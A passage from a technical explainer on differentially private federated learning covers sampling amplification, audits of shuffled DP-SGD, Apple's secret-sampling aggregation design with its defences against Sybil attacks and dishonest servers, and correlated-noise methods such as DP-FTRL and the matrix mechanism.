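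Suppose a server needs 10,000 phones out of a million, and its privacy calculation uses q = 1%. If only 50,000 phones are available when the round runs, each has a 20% chance of selection. A round with ε = 1 then has an amplified ε of about 0.3, which is 17 times the calculated 0.017. If only 10,000 phones are available, all of them take part and there is no amplification. The server can't correct the calculation by measuring availability, because each person's chance of selection depends on habits such as when they charge their phone, and an attacker may know those habits.

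The secrecy condition also fails with phones, because the server contacts them and can identify which ones take part. It can compare a with b directly, so the bound on Alice's privacy loss is again the full ε. Apple's researchers have designed a system that would hide the participants by having each phone determine locally whether to join and send its update anonymously.

A trusted server could keep the list of participants secret from everyone who later sees the model, but it could not make phones charge at random times. Central training on phones therefore can't rely on amplification either, and Google's centrally trained keyboard models use correlated noise, which doesn't need random sampling. The lack of sampling, which Daly and colleagues offer as an explanation, can make distributed training on phones less accurate than central training in a data centre, where the operator holds all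 the data and can sample from it freely. But it can't explain why distributed training is less accurate than central training on the same phones.

### Central training that shuffles its data

Even in data centres, much private training does not sample at random. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) explains that picking random records from a large dataset is slow, and that random sampling produces batches of varying size, which modern machine learning software handles inefficiently. Many programs instead shuffle the data, cut it into equal batches and work through them in order. Developers then often report the ε that random sampling would have given.

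If each of 100 batches is an independent 1% sample, any given record has a 37% chance of being in none of them. Shuffling instead uses every record exactly once, so an attacker knows that the record is in one of the batches.

No exact formula is known for the ε of shuffled training, so Annamalai and colleagues measured a minimum by attacking the training procedure. They ran it many times, sometimes with a target record and sometimes with a blank in its place, and had an attacker guess which was used. A given ε limits how often such guesses can be right, so the attacker's success rate gives a minimum for ε. For instance, if the attacker detects the record 50% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, the ratio of these rates is 50, and ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9.

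They tested 101 combinations of settings from two published papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. In about two thirds of them, the measured ε was substantially higher than the theoretical value for random sampling. For four of the datasets in those papers, the table shows the setting with the largest gap:

| Training data | Noise, in multiples of the clipping bound | ε with random sampling | Measured ε (at least) |
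|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The measurements in the table assume an attacker who chooses the contribution of every record in the dataset. Real training under such an attack would produce a useless model. Annamalai and colleagues also tried an attacker who controls only one contribution per batch. When the theoretical ε was 1, this attacker demonstrated an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 records, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000, which is no violation. An attacker who controlled only the target record never demonstrated an ε above the theoretical value. People whose data went into these models may therefore be in little additional danger. But the theoretical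 ε is supposed to limit privacy loss even in the worst case, and many of these settings exceeded it.

Small programming differences can weaken privacy further. Some programs shuffle only a small section of the data at a time, which raised the measured ε to 0.29 when the theoretical ε was 0.1. Others form the batches first and then shuffle their order, which raised it to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found this mistake in about 290 public code files for ordinary, non-private training, compared with 10,800 that correctly shuffled before forming batches.

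These results mean that part of central training's apparent advantage comes from an accounting error. A central model that reports ε = 3 but has a true ε above 12 used less noise than its stated guarantee requires, so a distributed model held to a true ε of 3 would look worse. An operator with all the data in one place can avoid the error in two ways that are unavailable when training on phones. It can sample properly and accept slower training, or it can use newer methods that assign records to batches almost as conveniently as shuffling and have known guarantees.

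### A limit on how little noise is enough

Even perfect sampling has a limit, which Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, express in a short formula. They consider one pass through the data in M shuffled batches, with noise of σ times the clipping bound. If

σ < 1/√(2 ln M),

then an attacker can tell whether a person's data was included much better than by guessing.

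The proof uses an attacker who, in the worst case, knows everyone else's contributions. Subtracting these from each noisy sum leaves M random numbers. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, they are all centred at zero, except that Alice's data shifts one of them by 1/σ. The largest of M such numbers is usually no bigger than about √(2 ln M), so a larger shift tends to stand out. The attacker therefore reports that Alice is present if the largest number exceeds 1/σ. With 390 batches, this detects her at least half the time and raises a false alarm in less than 12% of cases.

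The threshold falls very slowly as the data is split into more, smaller batches. It is 0.29 for 390 batches, 0.24 for about 5,000 and 0.17 for 23 million. Ertan and van Dijk prove that random sampling has the same threshold, although the attacker's advantage below it is about a third smaller.

Noise at the threshold is far too little for good privacy. For CIFAR-10 with 390 batches, ε is at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and at least 219 after 25. Even so, this noise and clipping together cut an image classifier's accuracy after 25 passes from 82.2% to 43.4%. With random sampling, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 81.8% to 45.7%. These losses are probably larger than they need to be, because Ertan and van Dijk used mostly training settings chosen for a model without noise. With batches four times as large, the noisy model reached 61.9%.

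The threshold doesn't hinder careful central training, which already uses more noise than that. The published settings in the audit table use noise between 0.73 and 3 times the clipping bound, and the example from Talwar and colleagues uses 5.1 times. But the threshold does limit how much sampling can help, which matters for the Android model.

Hartmann and Kairouz do not state how much noise the phones added, how many rounds the training took or how often one phone could take part. Suppose again that ε was 200 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and that training took 1,000 rounds. If the calculation allowed a phone to take part in every round, the noise was about twice the clipping bound. Secret random sampling at 1% would have reduced ε to roughly 1, so the lack of sampling would fully explain the weak guarantee. If the calculation instead limited each phone to ten rounds, the noise was only about a fifth of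 the clipping bound. That is below the threshold, and ε would have stayed far above 10 even with a trusted server and perfect sampling.

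## Apple's design for sampling devices in secret

Android's training server has to fill each cohort from whichever phones are available, and it can identify the ones that take part. Each phone could instead choose independently at random whether to join. Researchers at Google and DeepMind calculated in 2020 how much privacy these random choices would add, and a group at Apple later designed a system that would also hide the choices from the server.

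### Random check-ins

Balle, Kairouz and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins*, let every client choose its own moment to contribute. Training has m time slots, and each client contributes at most once:

1. With probability p, a client picks one of the m slots uniformly at random and checks in with the server at that time. Otherwise it sits out the whole training.
2. In each slot, the server picks one client at random from those that have checked in, sends it the current model and turns the others away.
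3. The chosen client computes its update, adds enough noise to protect itself with parameter ε₀, and sends the result.
4. If nobody checks in, the server uses pure noise as a dummy update.

The server needs no list of clients and doesn't have to know how many there are. For ε₀ below 1 and δ below 0.01, the whole training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε ≤ 7pε₀ · √(ln(1/δ)/m).

The √m comes from two effects. A given client is in any one slot with probability at most p/m, which reduces the privacy loss in that slot to roughly pε₀/m. Over m slots, the total loss grows in proportion to √m, to about pε₀/√m. With ε₀ = 1, 10,000 slots and δ = 10⁻⁶, a tighter version of the formula gives ε = 0.15 if every client checks in, and 0.0015 if p is 1%.

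A small p leaves more slots empty, and empty slots add only noise to the model. If a million clients each check in with a probability of 1%, about 10,000 check-ins are spread at random over 10,000 slots, and about 3,700 slots stay empty. Raising p to 3% leaves only about 500 empty, but it triples ε, and the server turns away two thirds of the clients that check in.

Balle and colleagues compare random check-ins with the random sampling of DP-SGD for one pass through n clients, one client at a time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is e^(ε₀)/√n for DP-SGD and e^(1.5ε₀)/√n for random check-ins. The two are close when ε₀ is small, meaning each client adds a lot of noise, but at ε₀ = 4 the check-in bound is about seven times worse. The paper is theoretical and proves that accuracy can match the best possible order for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. That proof does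 not cover neural networks, which are not convex.

Phones are rarely available throughout training, so Balle and colleagues also analyse clients that pick a slot from a limited window. The window's length then replaces m. With ε₀ = 1, a window of 10,000 slots again gives a guarantee of 0.15. A window of 100 slots gives 1.5, which is worse than the guarantee of 1 that the client's own noise already provides.

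Random check-ins also need a trusted server. The server sees who checks in and receives each client's update separately, so only the client's own noise protects the update from it. The amplified guarantee holds against people who later see the model, provided they cannot observe which phones contacted the server. Reviewers doubted that the method was fully practical, according to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins* (2020). Balle and colleagues concede that their assumptions will not hold in every real system.

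Later proposals changed parts of the scheme. In *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022), each available client decides in every round whether to take part and tracks its own privacy loss. In *Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins*, Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi (2022) move the trust from the server to a shuffler, a service that mixes up the clients' messages before the server sees them.

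### Joining a fixed number of rounds

When each client decides independently at random whether to join each round, some join much more often than others. With 2,500 rounds and a 2% chance of joining each one, the average client joins 50 rounds, but the busiest of a million clients joins about 85. In *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification*, Dong, Chen and Ozgur (2025) propose balanced iteration subsampling, in which each client joins exactly k of the T rounds, chosen at random. Random check-ins with p = 1 are the special case k = 1.

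The simpler of their two privacy bounds depends on how many rounds two independent random choices of k rounds out of T have in common, which is k²/T on average. If an attacker knows Alice's rounds, her privacy loss ρ is k/(2σ²), where σ is the noise in multiples of the clipping bound. If her rounds are secret and the noise is large, ρ is roughly (k²/T)/(2σ²). With k = 50 and T = 2,500, the average overlap is 1, so secrecy makes ρ about 50 times smaller. A small ε is roughly proportional to √ρ, so ε becomes about seven times smaller. This agrees with Apple's rule of thumb that secrecy multiplies ε by √q, where q = k/T.

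Over long training runs, fixing how many times each device or image is used hardly changes the result. Dong and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds with ε = 8, using each image either in exactly 655 rounds or in each round with probability 655/2,000. With the fixed number, the noise was 10.17 times the clipping bound and accuracy was 70.2%. Without it, the noise was 10.20 times the bound and accuracy was 70.1%. Fixing the number helps more in short runs, where an image selected at random in each round can appear in far more than its share of them. In one calculation with ε = 10, it allowed about ten more rounds out of 60.

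These experiments used central data, where hiding the choice of rounds is easy. On phones, the scheme still needs a way to hide from the server which devices take part.

### What the servers should learn

Talwar and colleagues at Apple first define an ideal function, which they call samplable anonymous aggregation. It includes each client independently with probability q and adds up the messages of the included clients. If at least B clients are included, it releases the sum. Otherwise, it releases nothing. Nobody learns which clients it included.

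Ordinary secure aggregation hides each client's update but not which clients are in the cohort. Talwar and colleagues see no clear way to hide who is in the cohort in a protocol like that of Bonawitz and colleagues, because the server relays the clients' keys between them.

Apple's design hides which phones take part in a round, and only those phones send messages. An easy alternative would be for every phone to send a message in every round, with phones that sit out sending encrypted zeros, but at q = 2% this would require 50 times as many messages.

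### From the phone to the sum

One round of the proposed system works as follows:

1. The phone downloads a public recipe. It states what to compute, how much noise to add, the sampling probability q, the minimum number of messages B, and the public keys of two servers, called the leader and the helper. The phone can check for itself that these settings give the promised privacy.
2. The phone tosses its own coin and joins with probability q. The server has no part in this decision.
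3. If the phone joins, it computes and clips its update and adds Gaussian noise with 1/B of the variance that the sum needs.
4. It splits the noisy update into two shares, one for each server. Each share alone looks like random numbers. It also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the servers check together that the update is within the permitted length without learning anything else about it.
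5. It attaches an anonymous token, which shows that the message comes from a real device that has not exceeded its limit.
6. It encrypts each share for its server and sends both through a chain of relays, as in onion routing, so that the servers cannot link the message to the phone.
7. The leader and helper check the proofs and tokens, and each adds up its own shares. Once they have at least B valid messages, they combine the two totals.

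The splitting works much like the masks in the earlier three-client example, in which A, B and C hold 5, 2 and 8 and everyone calculates modulo 100. Suppose the clients draw the random numbers 61, 17 and 90 and send them to the leader. Each client then subtracts its random number from its value and sends the result to the helper, which receives 44, 85 and 18. The leader's total is 68 and the helper's is 47, which add up to 115, or 15 modulo 100. Neither server can work out any client's value from its own shares.

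The phones work independently, so when one drops out, the others have no leftover masks to remove. Each phone sends only one message, and a phone that loses its connection before sending is not counted. The minimum B also prevents dropouts from reducing the noise too far. If the servers release nothing until 10,000 honest phones have contributed, and each adds 1/10,000 of the required variance, the sum always contains enough noise.

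The coin toss on the phone also limits the sampling probability. In the Android example, a server that needed 10,000 phones and found only 50,000 available had to use one in five of them. If each available phone instead tosses its own coin, weighted to give a 1% chance of joining, no phone's chance exceeds 1%, even if its charging habits are predictable.

Secret sampling slows training because only about 500 of those 50,000 phones join, and the servers must wait for more to become available. If a population of a million phones takes a day to supply the 10,000 participants for one round, 2,500 rounds take almost seven years. With 20 million phones, of which a million are available at any time, a round fills immediately. Talwar and colleagues cite keyboard populations from 1 million, for Portuguese in Portugal, to 16 million, for Portuguese in Brazil. Secret sampling at low rates therefore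 suits only the larger groups, unless the cohorts are smaller.

### From ε = 100 to ε = 1

The main numerical argument for the design is the training run described earlier, in which secret sampling at q = 2% gives a total ε of 0.8 over 2,500 rounds. Sampling lowers the ε of a single round from 1 to 0.034. Adding up the sampled rounds would still give 85, so the low total also depends on the careful accounting method used for DP-SGD.

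Talwar and colleagues summarise the gain as a reduction from about 100 to about 1. Secrecy accounts only for the last part, from 8.3 to 0.8. The rest comes from counting only the roughly 50 rounds that a client actually joins, which does not require secrecy.

A company can use the privacy gained from secret sampling to train more models. Under Apple's √q rule of thumb, the same total privacy budget allows 1/q times as many runs, which is 50 times as many at q = 2%. In the deployments that Talwar and colleagues consider, 1/q ranges from 20 to 10,000.

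They also calculated the error for histograms, which count how many people have each of K possible values, such as the words they type or the error codes on their devices. Only a limited number of devices could report for each histogram, and all the histograms together had to satisfy ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. With secret sampling, privacy added almost nothing to the error from asking only some of the devices. With plain aggregation, the squared error could be ten times as large.

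The advantage grows when most devices have nothing to report. Suppose 1% of 10 million devices have had an error, and 100,000 devices may send a message. A uniform sample would contain only about 1,000 devices with errors. If devices with errors instead reported with a probability of 50% and the others with a probability of 0.5%, the sample would contain about 50,000 devices with errors. This is unsafe with plain aggregation, because the server can identify the devices that report, and a device that reports probably had an error. Devices can use this more efficient method if the servers cannot identify which ones report.

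These results were calculated for specific settings, and the histogram task is simpler than training a model. Talwar and colleagues calculate ε for model training but do not measure how long a large model would take to train through the two servers and the relays.

### When a party is dishonest

The privacy proof assumes that at least one of the two servers is honest, that an attacker controls at most B/2 of the client devices, and that the relays and tokens work as intended.

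If the relays reveal the senders, the servers still see only the sum, but sampling no longer adds any privacy. In the training example, ε rises from 0.8 back to 8.3. The number of messages can also reveal a little about participation, but phones can disguise this by occasionally sending dummy messages.

If the leader and the helper collude, they can combine the two shares of each message and read every update separately. The senders remain anonymous, but each update contains only a small part of the noise, so its content may identify its sender. Histograms are safer because phones can add enough noise to give each report an ε of 4 on its own, and mixing 10,000 such reports lowers this to 0.61 even if the servers read them all. Talwar and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding protection for training is weaker and that known attacks can exploit this weakness.

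They suggest that different parts of one company could run the two servers. This would protect against an intruder or a rogue employee who gets into one of them, but it would do little against a decision by the company itself. Protecting against that requires a second server that belongs to someone else. The design also depends on the phone's software to toss the coin and add the noise as specified. In Apple's case, this software would be part of its own operating system.

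Accuracy requires more trust in the servers than privacy does, because either server can ruin the sum by changing its total. The proofs attached to the updates do not prevent this. Talwar and colleagues consider this risk acceptable because the organisations running the servers want a correct result.

### Surrounding one person with fake clients

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants. Suppose a batch must contain at least 10,000 messages, and a dishonest server wants to see Alice's update. It has to get Alice to take part, keep every other honest client's message out of the batch, and supply the other 9,999 messages itself. It can then subtract its own messages from the sum, which leaves Alice's update with one ten-thousandth of the intended noise variance.

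Apple's design makes each of these steps harder:

- Alice's phone tosses its own coin, so the server cannot make her join a particular round.
- The relays remove the senders' identities, so the server cannot tell which message is Alice's and discard the rest. A public log of recipes lets people check that everybody receives the same one, which prevents the server from inviting Alice alone.
- The tokens limit each device to one message per collection, so 9,999 fake messages require 9,999 devices that pass as genuine.

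Two parties issue tokens together, because a single party could link the token to the phone. An attester checks that the phone is real and stays within its limit, but does not see the token or its purpose. An issuer signs the token for that purpose without learning which phone it is for. Phones can collect tokens at random times and store them, so the time of a request reveals nothing about when the phone takes part.

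The leader and helper can also reject a batch if messages arrive at more than twice the expected rate. If real phones contribute at about the normal rate, at least half the messages in an accepted batch come from them. Their noise then has at least half the intended variance, so ε is at most about √2 times as large as intended.

If the attester approves fake devices, the limit on each device no longer helps, and only the check on the arrival rate remains. This matters if the company that vouches for the phones also runs one of the servers.

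A recipe's conditions can also single people out. If a recipe applies only to phones with a rare combination of settings, just one phone might qualify. Talwar and colleagues propose allowing only conditions that are not sensitive and that a large group is known to meet.

### Choosing a dishonest cohort

With ordinary secure aggregation, a dishonest server may not need to create many fake clients. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lotto* that if 1% of 100,000 clients collude with the server, there are 1,000 colluders, while a cohort often has only a few hundred clients. A server that chooses the cohort can fill most of it with colluders. Even a minority can weaken privacy. In a test with 70 clients per round and a planned ε of 6, the actual ε was 11.8 when 40% of the cohort added no noise.

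Lotto prevents this by having clients select themselves. Each client enters the round number and its secret key into a verifiable random function, which produces a number that looks random and a proof that the client calculated it correctly. The client joins if its number is below a threshold. The other participants verify the proof, so a colluder cannot make up a number that qualifies. To make sure it fills the cohort, Lotto selects about 30% more clients than it needs, and the server removes the surplus. If a dishonest server removed none of the colluders, their expected share would rise by a factor of only about 1.3.

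Jiang and colleagues calculate that with Lotto, if 1,000 of 200,000 clients collude, the chance of colluders making up more than 5% of a 200-client cohort is about one in eight million. Without Lotto, the server can always choose such a cohort. For a model of handwritten characters, they calculate that Lotto guarantees an ε of 1.8, compared with 265 when the server can choose the cohort freely. Lotto lengthened rounds by at most about 10%.

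The guarantee relies on an independent registry that issues the clients' keys and makes mass registration difficult. Lotto keeps the share of colluders in a cohort close to their share of the population, so it cannot help if most clients in the population are fake.

Lotto samples clients randomly but not secretly. The server receives the list of participants and sends it to the whole cohort, so the clients gain no amplification against the server. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) describes Aero, a system in which devices also select themselves and the aggregator verifies the result. This stops the aggregator from picking an honest device too often and a dishonest device from picking itself every time, but it again reveals to the aggregator which devices were selected. To keep individual selections secret, Apple's design omits this check and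 uses tokens to limit dishonest devices.

### One server or several

Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that deployed federated systems "cannot perform random sampling for privacy amplification", while Talwar and colleagues argued in the same year that Apple's design was feasible at scale. Both can be true because the systems differ in whom people have to trust. The Android model relied on one central server. Apple's design makes secret sampling possible by adding a second server, relays and token issuers, which people must trust not to work together.

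There is good evidence that the separate parts work at scale. Prio, the two-server method, has processed data for Mozilla and for Exposure Notification Private Analytics, a pandemic measurement system that Apple and Google described in a joint white paper. That system handled over 22 billion device contributions in a little over a year, with different organisations running the servers. Anonymous relays already serve private web browsing. But the pandemic system collected statistics, whereas training needs thousands of sequential rounds, each with large updates and little delay.

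Apple uses federated methods for speech recognition in Siri and for the QuickType keyboard (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*), and for identifying iconic scenes in Apple Photos (Daly and colleagues, 2024). These examples do not establish that Apple trains models with secret sampling. Talwar and colleagues propose samplable anonymous aggregation but do not report a deployment.

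Even if fully deployed, Apple's design would remove only one of the two obstacles that Daly and colleagues named. The other concerns correlated noise, a technique that Talwar and colleagues consider incompatible with their aim of having phones add the noise. They leave a secure version of it to future work.

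## Correlated noise, and why it needs memory between rounds

Secret sampling reduces the noise in every round, whereas correlated noise may add more to a single round than independent noise would, but later rounds cancel part of it. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method of this kind called DP-FTRL. Its privacy guarantee holds whatever order people take part in, even if an attacker chooses the order, so it suits phones that join whenever they are charging. But somebody has to remember the earlier noise and keep it secret.

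FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", an older training method that computes each new model from the running total of all updates. If the parameters can take any value, this gives the same models as ordinary gradient descent. In that case, DP-FTRL is DP-SGD with noise that depends on earlier rounds.

### Why the running sum matters

Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the summed updates of successive rounds. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the model after round t is

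starting model + x₁ + x₂ + … + x_t.

The noise in the model is therefore the sum of the noise from every round so far. If each round adds independent noise of variance σ², this sum has variance tσ² after t rounds.

Suppose the true sums of two rounds are 15 and 20, and the server draws the noises 6 and −2. With independent noise, it releases 21 and 18, which add up to 39 instead of the correct 35. If it also subtracts half of the first noise in the second round, it releases 21 and 15. This makes the second release less accurate, but the total is now 36, so its error shrinks from 4 to 1.

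*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, a book-length tutorial by Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), gives a longer example. It compares two runs of 40 steps of gradient descent on a simple function with two parameters, one with each kind of noise and both with the same privacy guarantee. Correlated noise raised the average error of a single step from 1.10 to 1.70, but it lowered the average error of the running sum from 6.02 to 2.34.

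### A tree over 1,024 rounds

DP-FTRL chooses its noise with a binary tree. Several groups proposed the tree method around 2010, partly for publishing running counts, such as the employer's count of employees in treatment for cancer.

Suppose training lasts 1,024 rounds, each client takes part in only one of them, and a single sum needs noise of variance σ². If the noise is independent across rounds, each update enters only one noisy sum, so variance σ² per round is enough. After round 1,023, the noise in the running sum has variance 1,023σ².

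Having the server add noise directly to each running sum instead would be no better. An update from the first round is part of all 1,024 running sums, so each sum would need noise with a variance of 1,024σ².

The tree is a compromise between the two. Its bottom row has 1,024 nodes, one for each round's sum. The next row has 512 nodes, each holding the sum of two neighbouring rounds, and the row above has 256 nodes for groups of four. This continues up to a single node that holds the sum of all 1,024 rounds. The server adds independent noise to every node and builds the running sums from the noisy nodes.

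Each update enters one node in each of the 11 rows. The privacy losses ρ of these 11 nodes add up, and ρ is inversely proportional to the noise variance, so each node needs a variance of 11σ².

The sum after round 1,023 needs only 10 nodes, because 1,023 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1. Its variance is 10 × 11σ² = 110σ², compared with 1,023σ² for independent noise. The standard deviation falls from about 32σ to 10.5σ.

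Round 1,023 is the worst case for the tree, because the sum after round t uses one node for each 1 in t's binary form. The sum after round 1,024 uses only the top node, so its noise has a variance of 11σ². Early in training, the tree does worse than independent noise. After the first round, its noise variance is 11σ² instead of σ². From round 64 onwards, the tree always does better.

The correlation comes from the switch between nodes. After round 1, the model contains the noise of the first bottom node. In round 2, the server removes all of that noise and adds the noise of the node for rounds 1 and 2. In round 1,024, it removes the noise of ten nodes at once, and the standard deviation of the noise in the model drops by a factor of more than three.

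Kairouz and colleagues suspect that such jumps disturb training. They found that DP-FTRL always performed better with momentum, which blends each step with earlier ones, and they conjecture that momentum smooths the jumps.

Alice's update changes the model, which affects everybody's later updates, so those could also carry traces of her data. Pillutla and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise, the privacy guarantee is still the same as if all the models had been fixed in advance, so only her own contributions affect it. This is not true of every kind of noise.

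### The matrix mechanism

The tree is one case of a general method, the matrix mechanism, which came from research on answering many database queries together. Let X be a matrix with one row for the summed update of each round. Let A be the square matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, so that the rows of AX are the running sums. The method has three steps:

1. Factor A into two matrices, A = BC.
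2. Compute CX and add a matrix Z of independent Gaussian noise.
3. Multiply by B and release B(CX + Z), which equals AX + BZ.

The computed running sums equal the true sums plus the noise BZ. C determines how much noise privacy requires, and B determines how much of that noise reaches the sums.

If Alice takes part only in round j, her update affects CX only through column j of C. The sensitivity is therefore the clipping bound L times the length of the longest column of C, and the entries of Z need a variance of σ² times that length squared. The variance of a running sum is the variance of Z times the squared length of the matching row of B. The largest variance of any running sum is thus

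σ² · (longest column of C)² · (longest row of B)².

Independent noise means C is the identity matrix, which has a single 1 in each column, and B = A. Over 1,024 rounds, the product is 1 × 1,024. Adding noise directly to the running sums means C = A and B is the identity, so the product is 1,024 × 1. In the tree, each column of C has 11 ones and no row of B has more than 10, so the product is 11 × 10 = 110.

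A much simpler choice also works, as an example with three rounds shows. Let C have the rows (1, 0, 0), (½, 1, 0) and (¼, ½, 1), and let B have the rows (1, 0, 0), (½, 1, 0) and (½, ½, 1), so that BC = A. The longest column of C has a squared length of 1 + ¼ + 1/16, or about 1.31, and the longest row of B has a squared length of 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. The largest variance is their product times σ², or about 1.97σ², compared with 3σ² for independent noise.

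With this choice, the server subtracts half of the previous round's draw from each new draw, as in the example with the sums 15 and 20. It can also subtract a different fraction λ. A larger λ cancels more noise but lengthens the columns of C, so every draw has to be larger. For 1,024 rounds, λ = 31/32 reduces the largest variance to about 32σ², which is lower than the tree's, even though this rule uses only the previous draw. The tree is better only in very long runs, because its variance grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, while this rule's variance grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

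A computer can also search for the best pair of matrices. For 1,024 rounds, the numerical results of Pillutla and colleagues correspond to a largest variance of about 8.7σ², or a standard deviation of about 3σ. Independent noise has a standard deviation of 32σ, more than ten times as large.

### How much there is to remember

The best matrices require a lot of memory because the noise in each round depends on every earlier draw. Each draw is a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters, and a run may have thousands of rounds. Much of the later research is about finding noise that is almost as good but needs less memory.

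A first simplification is to make the correction depend only on how long ago a draw was made. Matrices that do this are called Toeplitz matrices. With the best Toeplitz matrix, the server cancels half of each draw one round later, an eighth after two rounds, a sixteenth after three, and smaller and smaller parts after that. About 6% of a draw remains after 100 rounds, and about 2% after 1,000. The largest variance over 1,024 rounds is about 10.7σ², close to the optimum. The server still needs all the earlier draws, though, because it never completely cancels any of them.

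Banded matrices limit the memory by setting most of C to zero. With b bands, C has non-zero entries only on the diagonal and the b − 1 diagonals below it. The server computes the noise for each round by drawing fresh noise and subtracting fixed multiples of the noise it added in the previous b − 1 rounds, so it has to store b − 1 vectors. These vectors still include small multiples of much older draws. With two bands and a multiple of ½, the noise in round 2 is z₂ − ½z₁, and the noise in round 3 is z₃ − ½(z₂ − ½z₁), which includes a quarter of z₁.

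Buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) noise approximates the slow fading of the best Toeplitz noise with a few running totals, called buffers. Each buffer is a single vector. In every round, the server

1. draws fresh noise and subtracts a fixed multiple of each buffer,
2. adds the result to the sum of the clients' updates,
3. shrinks each buffer by its own factor, such as 0.9, and adds the noise it has just used.

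Noise decays quickly in a buffer with a factor of 0.9 but lasts for hundreds of rounds in one with a factor of 0.999. Combining buffers with different factors can closely approximate the long tail. With four buffers, the error over 1,024 rounds equals that of the best Toeplitz noise to three decimal places.

*DP-λCGD* (Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues, January 2026) uses the rule from the previous section, subtracting a fraction λ of the previous draw. Earlier work had used this rule as an illustration, but *DP-λCGD* was the first to train private models with it. The method also avoids storing the previous draw. A pseudorandom generator expands a small internal state into the noise, much as clients expand a seed into a mask in secure aggregation. If the server saves the state from the previous round, it can regenerate the noise when it needs to cancel it.

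Regenerating the noise made training less than 2% slower for image models with up to 632 million parameters and for the larger language models tested. Storing the noise in the computer's main memory and copying it back slowed some runs by as much as 78%.

The table compares the methods for 1,024 rounds in which each client takes part once. A vector is as long as the model.

| Noise | Largest variance of a running sum | What the server keeps |
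|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024σ² | Nothing |
| Tree | 110σ² | Up to 12 vectors |
| Previous round only, λ = 31/32 | 32σ² | One vector, or the generator's state |
| Banded, b bands | From 1,024σ² with one band to 10.7σ² with 1,024 | b − 1 vectors |
| BLT, four buffers | 10.7σ² | Four vectors |
| Best Toeplitz | 10.7σ² | All earlier draws, or the means to regenerate them |
| Best overall | 8.7σ² | The same, plus a matrix with about a million entries |

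The variance of the running sums is only a proxy for accuracy. Kalinin and colleagues found that the λ with the smallest error in the running sums did not always produce the most accurate model, and that the best λ varied with the task. They recommend tuning λ by experiment.

### Clients that come back

Many clients take part more than once, which makes correlated noise riskier. Suppose Alice contributes to two consecutive rounds, and the server subtracts nearly all of the first round's noise in the second. An attacker who adds the two releases sees both of her contributions with much of the noise cancelled out.

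The tree shows the same problem. If Alice takes part once, her update enters 11 nodes, and each node needs noise with variance 11σ². If she takes part in rounds 1 and 2, her two updates enter separate nodes in the bottom row but the same node in each of the ten rows above. Her contribution to a shared node can have length 2L, which counts four times as much as L because the lengths are squared. The required variance is (2 + 10 × 4)σ² = 42σ². If she takes part in rounds 1 and 513 instead, her updates share only the top node, and the required variance is (20 + 4)σ² = 24σ².

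The privacy calculation in the first published version of the DP-FTRL paper did not account for one person contributing several times to the same node when a single tree spans several passes through the data. Kairouz and colleagues corrected the calculation and the affected results. They also describe a simpler fix, which is to start a new tree for each pass and add up the privacy losses.

Newer methods require a minimum separation, which is the number of rounds that must pass before a client can take part again. If cohorts of 10,000 come from a population of a million phones, the separation can be at most 100 rounds, because by then every phone has taken part.

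Separating a client's rounds reduces the variance that correlated noise needs. For a client that takes part twice, correlated noise under the rule with λ = 31/32 needs almost four times the variance if the rounds may be consecutive, but only about 2.1 times if they are at least 100 rounds apart. Independent noise needs twice the variance whatever the gap. With banded noise, if the number of bands is no larger than the separation, a client's contributions affect separate rows of CX and do not reinforce one another, so the required variance grows only in proportion to the number of times the client takes part.

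Correlated noise loses its advantage if there is no limit on how often a person may take part. Pillutla and colleagues prove, for a model with one parameter, that independent noise minimises the largest error in the running sums when a person may take part in every round. Correlated noise can therefore help on phones only if there are enough phones to take turns and something enforces the waiting time between turns.

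### How much accuracy it gained

Kairouz and colleagues compared DP-FTRL with two versions of DP-SGD, one with the amplified privacy guarantee that random sampling allows and one without it. They trained image classifiers on the handwritten characters of MNIST and EMNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10, protecting single images. They also trained a model to predict the next word in Stack Overflow posts, protecting everything a user had written. δ was 10⁻⁵ for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁶ for EMNIST and Stack Overflow.

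DP-SGD was far less accurate without amplification. On all three image tasks, unamplified DP-SGD at the highest ε tested was less accurate than amplified DP-SGD at the lowest. Using batches four times as large did not close the gap. On CIFAR-10, amplification raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points at an ε of about 7.

DP-FTRL recovered most of this loss without sampling. With the same batch size and number of rounds, it was less accurate than amplified DP-SGD at small ε and more accurate at large ε. With batches four times as large, it matched or beat amplified DP-SGD at almost every ε, including the lowest on CIFAR-10. Those runs used at most 20 passes through the data. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10 and 50 on EMNIST, the ε above which DP-FTRL was more accurate rose but stayed below 15.

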